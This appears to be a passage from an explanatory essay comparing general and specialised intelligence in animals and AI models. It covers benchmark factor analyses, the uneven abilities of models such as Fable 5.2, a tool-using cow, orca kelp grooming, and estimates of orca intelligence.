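Some animals are far better at one thing than their general ability would predict. Birds that store food for the winter have to find it again, and many have an especially strong memory for places. Burkart and colleagues report that such abilities typically don't carry over to problems they didn't evolve to solve. Insects provide more extreme cases. A digging wasp that is interrupted while preparing a hole for its larva has to start the whole sequence again.

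The cleaner fish may be another specialist. In one test it chooses between two plates of food, one of which will disappear if the fish eats from the other first. Cleaners have often done better at this than primates, rats and pigeons. They face a similar problem on the reef, where some of the fish they clean swim away if they have to wait. Yet cleaners performed at chance in a test of whether they understood that a hidden object still exists. Lucon-Xiccato is cautious about attributing their self-control to cleaning, because at least one related fish that doesn't clean others also did well in a test of waiting for a larger reward.

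A general factor across species does not rule out specialists. A food-storing bird could rank in the middle on most tasks and near the top on memory for places. A test battery that left out memory for places would not measure the bird's best ability.

### Why general ability would evolve

Because general learning costs time and energy and may teach an animal nothing useful, its evolution needs an explanation.

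**Cultural intelligence.** Burkart and colleagues argue that learning from others makes general learning worth having. A young animal that pays attention to whatever its mother handles does not have to explore everything in the forest. Young orangutans and aye-ayes, for example, are very wary of objects they have not seen familiar animals use. But watching is rarely enough to acquire a skill, so the young animal must also practise by itself. Selection for learning from others should therefore improve individual learning as well.

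This fits the primate data, in which species whose members learn more from one another also innovate more and use more tools. It also fits the finding that chimpanzees from communities that use sticks as tools readily see a stick as a tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities do not. Two-year-old children did no better than chimpanzees on physical problems but much better on social ones. Humans may begin with an advantage in social learning and build other abilities on it, or they may just have a specialised social skill.

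The main difficulty is working out which ability led to the other. A species with good general learning would probably also learn more from others, whichever evolved first. Lucon-Xiccato describes a partial test that compared six species of cichlid fish, three of which raise their young cooperatively. It found no difference in self-control linked to social life. However, self-control is only one ability, and cooperative breeding need not involve much teaching or copying.

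According to the cognitive buffering hypothesis, a large brain is an advantage because it lets an animal invent new behaviour when conditions change. Burkart and colleagues cite studies in which bird species with larger brains innovated more and were more successful at colonising new places. A new habitat is a good test because the colonists could not have evolved responses to it in advance.

The octopus is hard to reconcile with this hypothesis. It is known for solving problems such as opening jars, but most species live only a year or two. If a large brain is worth growing because it helps an animal survive many bad seasons, an octopus has few seasons in which to benefit from one. In the simulations of learning in changing environments, short-lived organisms evolved to learn less often than long-lived ones. A defender of the hypothesis could answer that change within a day can matter as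 much as change between years. An octopus has no shell, hunts many kinds of prey and has to hide from many kinds of predator, so its life may be short and still very unpredictable.

Octopuses are even harder to explain by cultural intelligence, because they mostly live alone and hatchlings have no parent to copy. Cultural learning is therefore at most one of several routes to flexible behaviour. But octopuses may not be generalists at all. Their skill with jars might come from specialised abilities for prising food out of shells and crevices, and only a varied set of tests could distinguish these from general ability.

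Scott-Phillips and Barton (2017), in a reply to Burkart and colleagues, call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait", and argue that it supports no conclusions about how minds work or evolved. A general factor (*g*) describes differences between individuals, not the cognitive mechanisms each one has. If every mouse had the same ten specialised modules, and differences in health made all ten work better in some mice than in others, the mice would show a strong *g*. They would show no *g* if they all had an identical general learning mechanism instead.

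The logic is sound, and correlations alone can't establish a general mechanism. But in mice, researchers have also changed the general factor by training working memory, and have linked it to the activity of particular genes in the front of the brain. Something in the mice evidently affects several kinds of learning at once, and selection could act on it. It may be attention or working memory rather than an all-purpose ability to reason.

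### Survival and breeding in the wild

Selection can favour general ability only if animals that have more of it leave more descendants. Several field studies suggest that they sometimes do. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* reports a link with survival in its title. Ashton and colleagues tested 42 wild Australian magpies in 2018 and found that birds that did better on a battery of cognitive tests also had greater breeding success. Magpies in larger groups did better on the tests, which gives some support to the idea that social life develops general ability.

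Mate choice could also matter. Lucon-Xiccato reported that female sticklebacks preferred males with better self-control, perhaps because such males are less likely to eat the eggs they guard. Males showed no such preference. Male bowerbirds build elaborate structures to attract females, and one study of 21 males found that a weak general factor predicted their mating success. Another study, of 11 males, found a stronger general factor, but it did not predict mating success. With only 11 birds, a correlation has to exceed about 0.6 to be statistically significant, so the second study could easily have missed a real effect.

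Health could explain some of the positive results, because a well-fed animal may both learn faster and live longer even if its learning doesn't help it survive. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* found that in one species of wild bird, individuals with better general performance raised fewer young to the point of leaving the nest, which is harder to explain by health. These birds may have faced a trade-off like the one in Mery and Kawecki's fruit flies, whose larvae competed less well after selection for better learning. If so, a species could have plenty of inherited variation in general ability and still not evolve greater ability.

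## How abilities go together in AI systems

Researchers can give AI models a battery of tests, as they do with mice or pigeons. The tests for models are called *benchmarks*, and each is a standard set of questions or tasks with fixed scoring. Scores on different benchmarks correlate much more strongly across models than scores on different tests do across animals of one species. Yet the same model can do very well at one task and badly at another that people find no harder.

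### One large factor

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 language models' scores on ten benchmarks. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers in the same way.

*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) used a copy of the same leaderboard from 6 July 2026, which had complete scores on twelve benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and the first principal component explained 79% of the variation. The four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another, and they did not form a separate factor under the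 rule Zhu had fixed in advance.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gathered published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Across eight benchmarks, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, with an average of 0.82. Only 19 models had scores on all five core benchmarks, and among these the first component explained 90% of the variation.

| Subjects | Number | Tests | Share of first factor or component | Share of first component if tests were unrelated |
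|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models (Haznitrama and colleagues) | 156 | 10 | 75% | 10% |
| Model configurations (Zhu) | 96 | 12 | 79% | 8% |
| Models (Krakauer) | 19 | 5 | 90% | 20% |
| Matzel's mice (first experiment) | 56 | 5 | 38% | 20% |

At Zhu's average correlation, differences in models' scores on one benchmark would explain about 60% of the differences in their scores on another. The equivalent figure for the mice is about 5%.

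Studies disagree about how many smaller factors accompany the large one. According to Zhu, one team found three factors in 29 models and another found eight in 60, partly because researchers use different rules for deciding when a factor is too small to count. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement to test batteries that don't meet the conditions for factor analysis. One condition is that the tests cover most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set of tests for people, and AI may need a different set.

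### Epoch AI's capability score

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark can't compare models over a long period, because the best models soon get nearly everything right on an old benchmark and early models would get nearly everything wrong on a new one. But if models A and B were tested on one benchmark, and B and C on another, B's results can be used to compare A with C.

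Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues used software to find the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark combinations. The estimated capability was 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 1.60 and an α of 2, GPT-4 should score 50% and GPT-5 about 89%.

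For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. Ho and colleagues accept that no single number fully describes a model, and some of the formula's errors followed a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a software engineering test and often worse on a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

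Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for a pattern of this kind across the whole data set. The first component explained about half the variation, less than in the other studies, perhaps because the benchmarks were more varied and the analysis had to estimate many missing scores. The second component was of borderline statistical significance. It gave positive weight to tasks in which a model operates a computer or runs a simulated factory, and negative weight to video, visual puzzles and very hard maths. The five models with the highest scores on it were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

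### How a factor could arise without general ability

Scores on different benchmarks can correlate strongly just because the models differ greatly in age. Suppose older models average about 30 on both a maths benchmark and a vision benchmark, and newer ones average about 70 on both. Within each generation, the two scores are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 10 points. If half the models are old and half are new, maths and vision scores will correlate at 0.8 across all the models. Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own data. One of its benchmarks has scores for models ranging from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any other benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order.

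Differences in size can have the same effect, because larger models tend to do better at most things.

Developers also work on the same skills. The Claudiness post describes two possible worlds, "deep" and "contingent". In the deep world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each, but each new model improves at all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The post treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths. Experiments that train a model on one subject and test it on others are more direct evidence, but their results were mixed.

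Finally, benchmarks overlap. Most require a model to read a question, follow instructions and answer in a set form, and most models learn from much the same internet text. But overlap in subject matter seems to explain only a little of the correlation between scores. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median correlation of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them.

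### Removing the effects of date and size

To remove the trend over time, researchers use a model's release date to predict its score on each benchmark, then subtract the prediction from the actual score. The difference is how much better or worse the model did than was usual for its date. When Krakauer did this, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation among the five benchmarks was still 0.71.

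Zhu instead measured the first factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common. It fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the estimate is rough, and the interval for the change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. The standard test still found only one factor. So progress over time makes the factor look larger than it is among models of the same age, but probably doesn't create it.

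Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate capability from model size. He analysed 19 sets of reasoning problems, such as tracking shuffled objects and spotting logical fallacies. The average correlation between them was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he subtracted the score predicted from each model's number of parameters. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation and was fairly closely related to model size (*R*² = 0.47).

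Kearns then built a model in which capability depends partly on size, and scores depend on capability through an S-shaped curve. The dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The curve seems to be responsible for this split, because the shares were almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%) when he left size out, although he credits the separation of size from capability. All three factors also still tracked size. In Zhu's data, a similar transformation had the opposite effect and raised the first factor's share to 92%. Whether one factor dominates the scores therefore depends partly on the choice of statistics and data.

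Subtracting the effect of date or size can also remove too much. If larger networks do better because size gives them a more general ability, subtracting the effect of size removes some of that ability. Zhu makes the same point about date, since newer models really are better. Kearns regards a factor that tracks model size as a problem, but size doesn't show whether a network has one general ability or many separate ones, just as it didn't for primate brains.

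### Has the factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked and then declined. The first component explained 92% of the variation on his five core benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released between April and September 2024. He attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers stopped relying mainly on larger networks and began to tune models for code and connect them to tools. Among models released after September 2024, the first component explained only 64% of the variation on a set of four benchmarks, and a second factor seemed to separate long reasoning from recall.

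The evidence for a decline is weak. The first two periods have only seven models each, and random scores for seven models on five benchmarks would produce a first component explaining more than 58% of the variance about one time in twenty. The last period has four models, too few for any test, and Krakauer treats its second factor as unconfirmed. A statistical test did show a significant change in early 2024, but he warns that the sets of models it compared overlapped almost completely.

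Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the first two periods. As models approach the maximum score on a benchmark, the real differences between them shrink and random error makes up more of the remaining variation. This lowers correlations even without specialisation. Zhu's much larger sample from July 2026 still had one dominant factor, although the benchmarks were different.

Krakauer also reports signs of trade-offs. After he removed the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that abilities in different areas, such as knowledge and code, trade off against each other.

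But removing a general factor produces negative correlations automatically. Suppose *k* benchmarks all correlate equally. Subtracting each model's average from its scores leaves remainders that must add up to zero, so when one is high, the others must be low on average. The correlation between any two sets of remainders is then

−1 / (*k* − 1)

which is −0.25 for five benchmarks, almost exactly what Krakauer found. A better test of a trade-off is whether models that are unusually good at one task for their date are unusually bad at another. Krakauer's figures with only the time trend removed answer this, and all ten correlations were positive. Even the weakest, between school maths problems and graduate-level science questions, was 0.47. The benchmarks may still form groups, since some pairs correlated much more strongly than others, but nothing in these figures suggests that models pay for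 skill in one group with skill in another.

### Unevenness within one model

Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models from 2025 three tests that psychologists use on people. The models had to solve pattern puzzles, sort cards by a rule that changed without warning, and search boxes for hidden tokens, losing marks for reopening a box they should have ruled out. Each test came in text and image versions.

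The models did better with text than with images on all three tests. On the box search, the format made no significant difference for 11 human volunteers. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 in one image version and 0.99 when a text description accompanied the image, though the text added no new information. Several models scored near zero on the hardest image version, even with a full record of their earlier moves. People with such a record scored about 0.98. The gap between text and images fits the definition of jaggedness because people found the two formats about equally hard.

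Models' overall results on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks. Results on the picture version of the pattern puzzles hardly correlated with those averages (0.09), but the study included so few models that it could easily have missed a moderate link.

Small changes in wording could also make a large difference to models' performance. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the example of a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, because small kiwis still count. Researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that all the models they tested did substantially worse when irrelevant details like this one were added to simple maths problems. Those models are now old, so the result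 is weak evidence about current ones.

### The profile in late 2026

By late 2026, AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics. In a forecasting comparison run by the website Metaculus, the ten best bots were statistically tied with ten professional forecasters. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that November, solved two open problems in theoretical physics. The model also controlled a simulated two-armed robot better than most AI systems built specifically for robots.

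Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried the same model on various hard projects and described the results in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) there as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, and he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI.

| Project | What Fable 5.2 produced | What fell short |
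|---|---|---|
| Turn a tiny keyboard into a game console | Six games at the first attempt, with no public instructions to follow | Mollick reports no problem |
| Launch a business | A plausible service for equipment sellers, chosen from 22 ideas, with first issues drawn from the agendas of 201 local governments | Some of the systems needed to run it did not exist yet |
| Recreate a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 | A website covering 35 major works, in which Mollick's checks found no major errors | A dull first version, a childish second one, and readings of poems that ignored what Auden had said about them |
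| Do original research | A cleverly designed study of how registration fees affect the number of new companies | A paper of 182 pages, and a plan that the model never properly registered in advance |

The research paper grew so long because Fable 5.2 answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. It fixed the problems with the literature course within minutes, but it had not noticed any of them until Mollick pointed them out. It was therefore much better at producing work than at judging whether the work was finished or good.

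These are one person's impressions of projects he chose himself, and he had no human experts do the same projects for comparison. He stopped the business before it could succeed or fail, and nobody has fully checked the research. He also found it hard to tell whether some faults came from the AI, from a difference in taste or from his own instructions.

In April 2025, Mollick used "Jagged AGI" for models so unreliable that people often needed expertise to know where to trust them (quoted in Willison, 2025). By November 2026, he thought the unevenness of AI abilities no longer consisted mainly of simple errors or made-up facts, which made it harder to describe.

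### Are the gaps closing?

Karpathy traced jaggedness to what training rewards, while Mitchell focuses on how language models learn. In The Yale Review, she points out that people explore the world with their bodies, seek out information and care about what happens, whereas a language model learns mainly by predicting text. She takes the models' strange errors as a sign that any world models they contain are unlike ours. She also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that these systems "generalize dramatically worse than people."

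Mitchell doubts that benchmark scores are a good guide to ability, for several reasons. A model may have seen the questions during training. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. A system can also get correct answers by relying on incidental features. One network that classified skin lesions had learned to associate rulers with cancer, because photographs of malignant lesions often included one. And exams for people are written on the assumption that the test-taker has not memorised a large part of the internet.

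Leaked questions could also affect the general factor. If newer models have seen more of the questions from many public benchmarks, their scores on those benchmarks will rise together.

The contrary view is that the gaps are real but temporary. Mollick's two descriptions support it, and so do Fable 5.2's results with robots. If models did badly at physical tasks because they had no body and learned mainly from text, robot control should have been one of the last gaps to close. Anthropic says the model also improved at robot tasks it had never been explicitly trained on, which would be a striking case of transfer. Mollick himself expects further change, and *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Downes, 2026) quotes him wondering "a bit anxiously" how long the jagged phase will last.

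Mitchell's criticism fits some of the remaining gaps better than others. She says AI systems lack a sense of when to be confident, and Fable 5.2 similarly failed to notice faults in its own work. But it corrected them easily once Mollick described them, so it had the skill to do better.

Closing every gap wouldn't show that models have one general ability. If abilities improve together only because developers train each one, developers could still close the gaps one at a time by paying for training data on each weak skill. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to this approach, but expects it to continue only while growth and investment pay for it. A better test would be whether models improve on an unusual task that nobody had trained them for. Outsiders would find this test difficult to arrange because they don't know what the training data contained.

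### Why both findings can be true

The factor studies found that a model's score on one benchmark is a good guide to its rank on others. Even a large general factor like this only describes differences between models, so each model can still be very jagged, meaning much better at some tasks than at others, as the invented Systems X, Y and Z were. The finding therefore need not contradict Mitchell, who writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI.

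The usual method of analysis also hides unevenness. Zhu first rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This makes benchmarks with different units comparable, but it removes the difference between an average score of 90% on one benchmark and 20% on another. A task on which every model scores zero drops out of the analysis, because scores that don't vary can't be correlated with anything.

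A single average has a similar weakness. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) point out that an average can't distinguish a model that fails only on trivial tasks from one that fails only on the hardest. They recommend also using Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure of generality.

The unevenness becomes obvious when people take the same tests. Most people solve nearly all the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many models have done well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles. No single scale can rank both people and models correctly on both benchmarks, even if one scale works well for the models alone. A new model that beats its predecessors at coding will therefore probably beat them at science too, but a model that codes as well as a human expert may still lack abilities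 that every human expert has.

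## Abilities that observers of animals have missed

People have kept cattle for at least 10,000 years, and about 1.5 billion are alive today. But the first scientific report of a cow using a tool flexibly appeared in January 2026, in the journal *Current Biology*. "It's shocking that we're only discovering this now," Antonio Osuna-Mascaró, who co-wrote the report, said in Scientific American's *A tool-using cow is challenging what we know about farm animal intelligence*.

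### Veronika and the broom

The cow, Veronika, is a Swiss Brown kept as a family pet in the Austrian village of Nötsch. She was 13 when the report appeared. More than ten years earlier, her owner, an organic farmer and baker, had noticed that she picked up sticks and scratched herself with them. According to *Flexible use of a multi-purpose tool by a cow*, published by the University of Veterinary Medicine in Vienna (Vetmeduni), a friend of his filmed her and sent the video to Alice Auersperg, a biologist at the university who had just published a book on inventive animals. Auersperg was getting many messages like this. She told DW (*Meet Veronika, the clever cow with tools to scratch herself*, 2026) that such a video could be a deepfake or show a heavily trained trick, so she and Osuna-Mascaró went to see the cow.

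Osuna-Mascaró then ran 70 trials. In each, he laid a deck brush on the ground, with the bristles pointing left or right at random, and recorded which end Veronika used and which part of her body she scratched. She used the bristles about 2.5 times as often as the handle, mostly on her back and other firm areas, with long, forceful strokes. She used the handle on her udder, belly and navel flap, with careful pokes. The researchers thought her use of the handle was a mistake until they noticed which parts of her body she was using it on.

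Veronika evidently chose which end to use. With random placement, a cow that just grabbed the nearer end would have used both ends on all parts of her body. Among nonhuman animals, researchers had previously convincingly documented this use of one tool for several purposes only in chimpanzees.

How she came to choose is less clear. Auersperg says that flexible tool use usually takes some planning. But stiff bristles presumably hurt on an udder, and Veronika had years to find that out, so simple associative learning, of the kind that could teach a model animal to open nuts, might have been enough. In Scimex's *Can cattle use tools?*, Osuna-Mascaró also points out that researchers generally consider using a tool on one's own body less complex than using it on something else.

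One animal can show that a species has a capacity but not how common it is, as Christian Nawroth, who studies farm animals, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *It is demonstrated for the first time that a cow can use* (2026). Veronika came to Auersperg's attention because she did something unusual, so she is not a random sample. The researchers think the difference lies in her long life, open meadow and many objects to pick up, rather than in exceptional intelligence. There are also anecdotes of tool use in cattle from South Asia, and Smithsonian magazine's *A Cow Named Veronika Can Scratch Her Back With a Broom* mentions others about goats and water buffalo. The researchers have asked the public for more sightings, which could show that Veronika is not unique. Estimating how common the ability is would also require knowing how many cows have sticks and free time but never use the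 sticks as tools.

Veronika's owner says she needed years of practice to perfect her technique. An ordinary farm cow therefore probably can't use a brush as she does, and a test that found no tool use in that cow would be correct. But the cow may share Veronika's capacity to learn the skill, and a short test would miss that capacity.

### Other late discoveries

Cooperrider (2026) writes in *Island of the tool users*, an introduction to an interview with Auersperg, that tool use is rare among animals but perhaps not as rare as biologists once thought. Observers have reported many examples since Jane Goodall saw a chimpanzee fishing for termites in 1960. Some of these are little evidence of intelligence. Digger wasps, for instance, close their burrows with stones, even though their routines are rigid.

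In 1996 the biologist Gavin Hunt reported that wild New Caledonian crows make hooked tools, which they use to pull insects out of crevices. In 2002, researchers at Oxford gave two captive crows a choice between a straight wire and a hooked one for lifting a small bucket of food out of a tube. After one crow took the hooked wire away, the other, Betty, bent the straight wire into a hook and got the food. The researchers had not set out to test whether crows could make a hook from wire.

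In 2009 Julian Finn and colleagues described tool use that divers had seen in veined octopuses off Indonesia. The octopuses carried halves of coconut shells beneath their bodies and later hid inside them. An octopus moves awkwardly while carrying a shell and gets no protection from it until it hides inside.

The Southern Residents are a population of orcas, or killer whales, in the Salish Sea, between Washington State and British Columbia. Their case is more surprising because they are among the most studied orcas in the world, according to Smithsonian magazine's *These Killer Whales Make Tools From Kelp to Massage Each Other*. In June 2025, *Manufacture and use of allogrooming tools by wild killer whales* reported that they tear off short stalks of kelp, and that two whales then rub a stalk between their bodies.

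The habit isn't rare. BBC News' *Killer whales make kelp tools to 'massage' each other* reports that the team recorded 30 bouts on 12 days in 2024, and that its leader, Michael Weiss, expects to see at least one pair doing it whenever a drone is overhead. According to Science News' *Killer whales may use kelp brushes to slough off rough skin*, the behavior was among the first things the team saw with a new drone that had a powerful zoom. The stalks are short and the whales hold them between their bodies, so earlier observers were probably too far away or at the wrong angle to see them.

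### Why abilities go unseen

An animal may fail a test because the apparatus doesn't suit its body. Gibbons once seemed worse than other apes and monkeys at pulling in food on a string. But gibbons have long, hook-like hands for swinging through trees, which makes it hard for them to pick up a string from a flat surface. In 1967 the psychologist Benjamin Beck raised the strings to shoulder height, and the gibbons solved the problem. Elephants failed to show that they recognised themselves in a mirror much smaller than they were. In 2006, with a mirror large enough to show the whole body, one elephant out of three repeatedly touched a mark on her head that she could see only in the reflection.

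Observers may also miss an ability because the animal has little motivation to show it. Male guppies with large brains had no clear advantage in tests when the reward was food, but seemed to have one when the reward was a female. Captive orcas are often less willing than bottlenose dolphins to take part in training, which makes it hard to compare how fast the two species learn.

Some abilities have no use in an animal's ordinary life. Rooks are not known to use tools in the wild, yet in 2009 Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery reported that captive rooks quickly learned to use several kinds, and even bent wire into hooks. Observers in the field would have missed this, however long they watched. An ability to use tools could also go unnoticed in most cattle, because farms seldom give them anything to manipulate.

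Finally, scientists may miss an ability because they aren't looking for it. Auersperg told DW that biologists normally look for tool use in more exotic species than cows, and that people assume cows are stupid because they are livestock. Veronika's owner had watched her use sticks for a decade, so the delay in recognizing her tool use came from a lack of scientific attention.

### Two opposite mistakes

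Psychologists have good reason to be cautious about claims of animal intelligence. In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching his questioners, who unknowingly tensed as he tapped and relaxed slightly when he reached the right number.

In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that one should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Applied to Veronika, this rule, known as *Morgan's canon*, favours learning from the feel of the bristles over planning. It would also have been useful in interpreting Betty's behaviour. In 2016 biologists reported that wild-caught New Caledonian crows often bend their twig tools, so Betty may have been adapting a habit of her species, with less insight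 into hooks than people had assumed.

The opposite mistake, which the primatologist Frans de Waal called "anthropodenial", is to deny animals an ability because it seems too human. He argued that when closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption may be that both use the same mental process, since evolution would otherwise have had to produce the same behaviour twice. That argument is stronger for chimpanzees than for cows or orcas, whose ancestors separated from ours much earlier.

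Morgan's canon is about how to explain something an animal has been seen to do, so it does not itself imply that an animal lacks an ability. Morgan later added that it does not rule out a higher faculty for which there is independent evidence. The mistake is to conclude that an animal lacks an ability because no one has found evidence of it. This mistake is more serious when the ability was unlikely to show up even if the animal had it.

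### What repeated failures show

Suppose a species has an ability, and any one test has a probability *d* of revealing it. If the tests are independent, the chance that *n* of them all miss it is

(1 − *d*)^*n*

With *d* = 0.2, a single test misses the ability 80% of the time, but ten tests all miss it about 11% of the time. If the ability initially seemed as likely as not, ten failures should lower its estimated probability to about 10%, assuming the tests never produce a false success.

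Tests that share a flaw add much less. Suppose there is an even chance that all ten use an apparatus the animal can't handle, in which case none of them can succeed. If the apparatus is suitable, each has a 40% chance of revealing the ability. A single test still succeeds one time in five on average. But the chance that all ten miss it is now

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6^10 ≈ 0.50

and someone who began at even odds should still think there is about a one-in-three chance that the ability exists. Nearly all the remaining doubt is about the apparatus, which further tests of the same kind can't reduce. Using two kinds of apparatus for five tests each, with separate even chances of a flaw, would cut the chance of missing the ability to 29%.

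Years of observation can share a flaw too. People watched the Southern Resident killer whales without a clear view from above, so each extra day did little to show whether the whales used kelp. Drone footage showed that they did almost at once.

### The case for highly intelligent orcas

In 2024 Simon Skade, who works on AI alignment, argued that orcas might be at least as intelligent as humans without anyone having noticed. His main evidence was an estimate that an orca has about 43 billion neurons in its cerebral cortex, compared with about 21 billion in a human. Among the other mammals he looked at, species with more cortical neurons seemed to behave more intelligently, though he and a friend had made up the intelligence scores.

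He also thought orcas could have evolved such intelligence. They hunt in groups, and some populations make waves to wash seals off floating ice. Different populations have different calls, which the young take about a year and a half to learn. An orca eats about 50 times as many calories a day as a person, so a large brain uses a smaller share of the orca's food. Competition within a complex society might have favoured intelligence, as it may have in humans.

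Skade answered the objection that orcas have no technology by pointing out that they have no hands. The argument is an old one. Fields wondered in *Are Whales Smarter Than We Are?* how life on Earth would have differed if humans had kept their large brains but had flippers. On Skade's account, early humans began to build a civilisation as soon as they were clever enough, whereas orcas could have kept getting cleverer without building one. Orcas have also never been given years of schooling in abstract problems, and a visitor who had met only human hunter-gatherers might not have guessed that people could do physics.

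Skade initially estimated a 20% chance that the average orca's potential was at least six standard deviations above the human average. Six standard deviations above average would be an IQ of 190, which about one person in a billion would reach if scores followed a bell curve that far out.

### How many neurons an orca has

The figure of 43 billion neurons in the orca cortex is doubtful. It matches the measurements in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums may limit* (2019), for which Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues counted neurons under a microscope in thin slices from four places in one orca's cortex. They found an average of about 16,270 per cubic millimetre. The brain weighed 6,215 grams, of which 44% was cortical grey matter, or about 2,640 cubic centimetres. Multiplying the density by this volume gives 43 billion, so any error in the average density causes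 a proportional error in the total. The counts dated from the 1980s, and Ridgway and colleagues acknowledged that the method could be questioned.

Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, instead cut half of a minke whale's brain into blocks, broke each block down into an even suspension of cell nuclei, and counted the nuclei in small samples. Because the suspension is even, it doesn't matter which part of the cortex a neuron came from. They found 3.2 billion cortical neurons, a quarter of an earlier estimate from brain slices. They think the earlier researchers sampled too little, counting at most 215 neurons per brain.

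| Animal | Cortical neurons estimated from slices | Cortical neurons by the suspension method |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | – | 6–7 billion |
| Minke whale | 12.8 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Orca | 43 billion | 4.7 billion (predicted) |

The prediction for orcas comes from a rule that relates brain mass to neuron number in cattle, giraffes and their relatives, the group from which whales evolved. Nobody has used the new method on an orca, and the minke whale count comes from one specimen of a filter-feeding species. The rule could underestimate the number of neurons in orcas. Ridgway and colleagues used a single method on both an orca and a beaked whale, and found a higher density of neurons in the orca, although its brain was three times as large. But even three times the predicted number would be about 14 billion neurons, fewer than humans have.

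Large whale brains may also have evolved partly for other reasons. One hypothesis is that they evolved to produce heat, because a body loses heat about 90 times faster in water than in air at the same temperature. Orcas also use part of their brain for sonar. Ridgway and colleagues note that orcas dive for only about ten minutes, while the beaked whale can stay down for more than two hours, and they suggest that one reason is the amount of oxygen the orca's brain uses. A brain that needs so much oxygen and food must have brought some advantage, but that could have been skill at catching fast, energy-rich prey.

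Neuron counts are an uncertain guide to intelligence. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, a paper on fossil vertebrates, calls the evidence ambiguous even in primates. Within species, having more neurons was associated with better performance in guppies bred for large brains but not in laboratory mice.

### Greenblatt's estimate

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt showed that Skade's conclusion was doubtful even if the count of 43 billion was right. He started from the relation between brain size and IQ among people:

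1. Brain size and IQ correlate at about 0.3, and the standard deviation of brain size is about 12%.
2. Doubling a brain therefore amounts to about six standard deviations of brain size, which predicts a rise in IQ of 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 standard deviations.
3. Some of the correlation probably comes from things that affect both, such as nutrition and harmful mutations. Greenblatt cut the figure to 1.2.
4. Orcas presumably also differ from humans in how their brains work. He guessed that this puts them four standard deviations behind at tasks such as research.

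The total is 1.2 − 4 = −2.8, or 2.8 standard deviations below the human average. Allowing for wide uncertainty in each number, he estimated about a 5% chance that orcas were more than four standard deviations above the human average. He reduced this to 1% because their behaviour in the wild didn't seem that intelligent.

The fourth step has the largest effect and the least evidence. Greenblatt based it on a comparison with chimpanzees, assuming that brain size accounts for about half of the gap between them and humans. Skade also objected that differences among people are a poor guide to differences among species. A person with an unusually large brain has genes tuned for an average one, whereas when a species evolves a larger brain, its other traits can evolve to suit it. Doubling brain size over many generations might therefore help more than the correlation among humans suggests. Skade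 later came to think Greenblatt's method was reasonable, partly because most people's brains are close enough to average for this effect to be small.

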